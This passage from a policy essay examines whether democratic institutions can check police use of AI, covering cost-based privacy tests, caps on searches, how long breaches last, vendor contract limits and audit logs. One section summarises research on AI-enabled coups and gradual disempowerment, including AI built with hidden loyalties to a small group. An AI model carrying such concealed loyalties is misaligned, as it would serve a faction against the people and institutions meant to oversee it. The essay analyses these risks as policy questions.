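The GPS figure covers four hours of agents' time to fit and remove the device, plus a $40 monthly fee. Nobody has to be on duty while the device is in place.

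The 28 days come from *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that police had searched a suspect by fixing a GPS device to his car. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in a separate opinion that the greatest protections of privacy before computers were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Bankston and Soltani turned this into a rule of thumb. If a new technique costs no more than a tenth as much as the old one, it removes a practical protection that people had relied on, and the Fourth Amendment should protect them instead. Following a suspect with five cars costs about 2.6 times as much as using a beeper, so beepers pass the test, which fits the Court's acceptance of them in the 1980s. A beeper costs nearly 300 times as much as GPS, so GPS fails.

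Bankston and Soltani acknowledge that the rule's factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. Critics could also object that the rule penalises police for becoming efficient. Unless judges keep comparing with the older method, two successive fivefold price cuts would each pass, though together they would make surveillance 25 times cheaper.

Bankston and Soltani's figures also leave out the cost of reviewing the data once police have it. In 2014 that cost still limited police, because a detective had to read the messages or look at the map. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detective takes two minutes a page to read 10,000 pages from seized phones. That is 333 hours, or about $16,700 at $50 an hour. If software does it for $20, the cost falls by a factor of more than 800. Bankston and Soltani applied their rule only to location tracking, though they hoped it would be useful elsewhere. By the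 same logic, AI that reads everything would be a larger change than GPS was.

*Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes a more direct replacement, a legal cap on the number of searches and seizures police may carry out in a given period. A cap would make searches scarce again without asking a judge to estimate costs. It would also be easy to check if the software counted its own searches and somebody outside the police could see the total. Police would object that a cap would restrict them most in months with many murders, so it would probably need exceptions, which tend to grow.

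### How many uses before someone stops it

The damage from a breach depends on how often police use the tool and on how long the breach lasts:

uses before correction = uses per day × days until someone finds and stops the breach

The following numbers are illustrative. The 720-day delay is close to the two years during which New Orleans officers received live face alerts.

| Uses per day | Days until found and stopped | Uses before correction |
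| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 throughout | 720 | 7,200 |
| 10 at first, doubling every 180 days | 720 | about 39,000 |
| 160 throughout | 720 | 115,200 |
| 160 throughout | 45 | 7,200 |

The second row ends at 160 uses a day. If the next breach begins at that rate, institutions would have to find and stop it in 45 days to keep the total the same as in the first row. Few of the checks on police AI have worked that fast. The Texas state police network has already reached large volumes, with about 615,000 searches in one month.

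The table is too pessimistic in one way, because more use gives people more chances to notice. Suppose that each improper use has a 1 in 5,000 chance of coming to light, and that the authorities then need 220 days to stop the practice while the council debates, lawyers draft documents and the contract's notice period runs. At 10 improper uses a day, discovery takes 500 days on average, and the total is again 7,200. At 160 a day, discovery takes only about 31 days, but another 35,200 improper uses follow before the practice stops, so most of the harm happens after discovery. The total is 40,200, which is much lower than 115,200 but still more than five times the total at 10 a day.

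That result depends on the 1 in 5,000 chance that logs, witnesses or records requests will expose a breach. If software discards its drafts, that chance may be close to zero, and heavier use won't help expose breaches. But software can shorten the second stage, since a supplier can change a setting for every customer in an afternoon, as Flock could when it cut its default retention period. A city council can't change the habits of 500 detectives that quickly. The supplier may not be willing to make such a change against its customers' wishes, though.

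### The pessimistic case

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and enforce laws. Police and soldiers come from the population, so a government can't antagonise it too much, and individual officers can refuse an order. If AI does the work, the government loses this reason for restraint and gains a stronger security force. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections and oversight boards to continue to exist but lose control over the systems that carry out policy. Reviewing those systems might require more AI.

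Police oversight gives some support to the worry that the same checks might not work on more capable AI. Scotland's biometrics commissioner, for example, gave the force a good report with hardly any data on its face searches. But oversight bodies were weak before capable AI arrived, for reasons such as lack of money, secrecy and limited legal powers, which a legislature can fix.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, deals with a faster danger. Anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate, and they describe three ways AI could remove that need. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal to them personally, someone could build hidden loyalties into AI that others then adopt, or a small group could get exclusive access to the strongest systems. We can learn little about hidden loyalties from police tools, but more about access,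 since Axon could list Frederick's AI-written reports when Frederick could not.

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor", in which the state and society are strong enough to check each other. They worry that AI that matches human experts could push a country out of the corridor, either towards a despotic state that watches everyone or, if criminals and companies gain powers that the government lacks, towards an absent state. The second danger matters to anyone who wants tight limits on police AI, because a force that can't investigate AI-enabled fraud will lose public support, and the public will have less patience for limits.

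Bullock and colleagues also expect automation to remove discretion, such as an official's decision to let someone off with a warning. Discretion can be lenient or biased. People tolerate many laws because police enforce them only occasionally, so software that applied a traffic law to every driver equally might be less fair than it sounds.

These arguments rest on proposed mechanisms rather than observations. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progresses without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Police AI has had interruptions, as when hundreds of towns dropped plate readers within two years, largely because the cameras had become more intrusive and more people noticed. Anyone who predicts a gradual loss of influence has to explain why that kind of reaction would stop.

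### Limits that companies write

AI companies can forbid certain uses in their contract terms, which can apply to every customer at once. In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling facial recognition to American police or said they would not sell it. This had little effect because police mostly bought it from specialist companies that kept selling.

A more serious clash over AI models came in 2026, when the US Defense Department wanted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to allow any lawful use of them. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the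 department within hours of the president's order and said that it included similar limits. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

A company's refusal can force a public debate about a use of AI that officials would have preferred to decide on privately. But a government that dislikes the terms can change suppliers or punish the company, and if anyone can download the model, there may be no supplier to refuse. Voters also have no say in what a company chooses to forbid. *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test* (Ferguson, 2022) proposes designing controls on the assumption that whoever holds a surveillance power will abuse it. Contract terms do badly by that standard because a company can drop them when it needs the sale. A law with the same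 content would bind every supplier and the government.

### Reasons to expect better

The record of checks on police AI is probably too optimistic a guide to how well they would work on the armed forces or the intelligence services. American policing has thousands of separate buyers, most of which must answer records requests, while a defence ministry is one large buyer that can keep its contracts secret. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems used only for national security. But if a parliament gave them the power and the staff, inspectors with security clearance could examine a single ministry's system far more easily than they could visit every sheriff's office in Texas.

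AI can also help the people doing the checking. Software could screen a whole year of British face searches for blurred pictures and pass the worst to an inspector, who could otherwise check only a sample. A defence lawyer could use AI to read thousands of pages of disclosure overnight. Vendors already sell this kind of software to government. Police Magazine's *Veritone Launches New AI-Powered Assess Tool to Accelerate Public Sector Investigations* (2026) announces a product for audits and compliance as well as investigations. Because California's first drafts are saved, an auditor there could compare each one with the signed report and find the officers who change nothing. This wouldn't be possible in most other states, which have no saved drafts to compare.

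So the reply is strong where records exist and auditors can get them, but weaker on whether anyone acts on the findings. New York's police, for example, kept ShotSpotter after a competent audit. *Policing's Information Problem* argues that elected officials lack the information to judge whether police keep the public safe, and so defer to them, partly out of blind trust and fear of the police lobby. Better analysis would supply that information but would not remove the fear.

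Automatic logs can be much better than paper records. Flock's software recorded the time and stated reason for every plate search in Texas, which no clerk would have done. *Visible Policing* blames weak oversight partly on technology that operates out of sight, and an AI system that recorded every query and every document it opened would make its work visible to overseers. Such a system would cost little to build, but Axon's case shows that a company may choose not to keep these records when its customers don't want them. A legislature therefore has to require them before police buy the product.

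The loss from giving up a tool is a harder objection to answer, because it grows as the tool improves. *Watching Every Move*, a blog post, repeats Flock's claim that it helped return more than 10,000 missing people in a recent year. If even a tenth of those people would otherwise have stayed missing, a council that removes the cameras is accepting a serious loss. Police would fight much harder for an AI that solved old murders than most of them fought for PredPol, and many residents would side with them. Bans would probably become rarer. Conditions on use might be easier to win, because a department that broke them would risk losing a more valuable tool.

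Democracies have also corrected course very late in the past. The US Supreme Court accepted warrantless beeper tracking on public roads in 1983, and 29 years passed before five justices objected to long-term GPS tracking. From 1956 to 1971, the FBI ran a secret programme to disrupt civil rights groups and other political organisations. Activists exposed it by stealing paper files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania, a Senate committee investigated, and in 1978 Congress required court orders for national security wiretaps.

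These corrections lasted for decades, but they came too late for many of the people the FBI had targeted, including Martin Luther King. They also depended on people being free to organise, publish and vote while the abuse continued. No police tool has yet taken away those freedoms in the countries considered here. Facial recognition at protests comes closest, because it can keep away the people who would demand a correction, as Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch said it did in her case.
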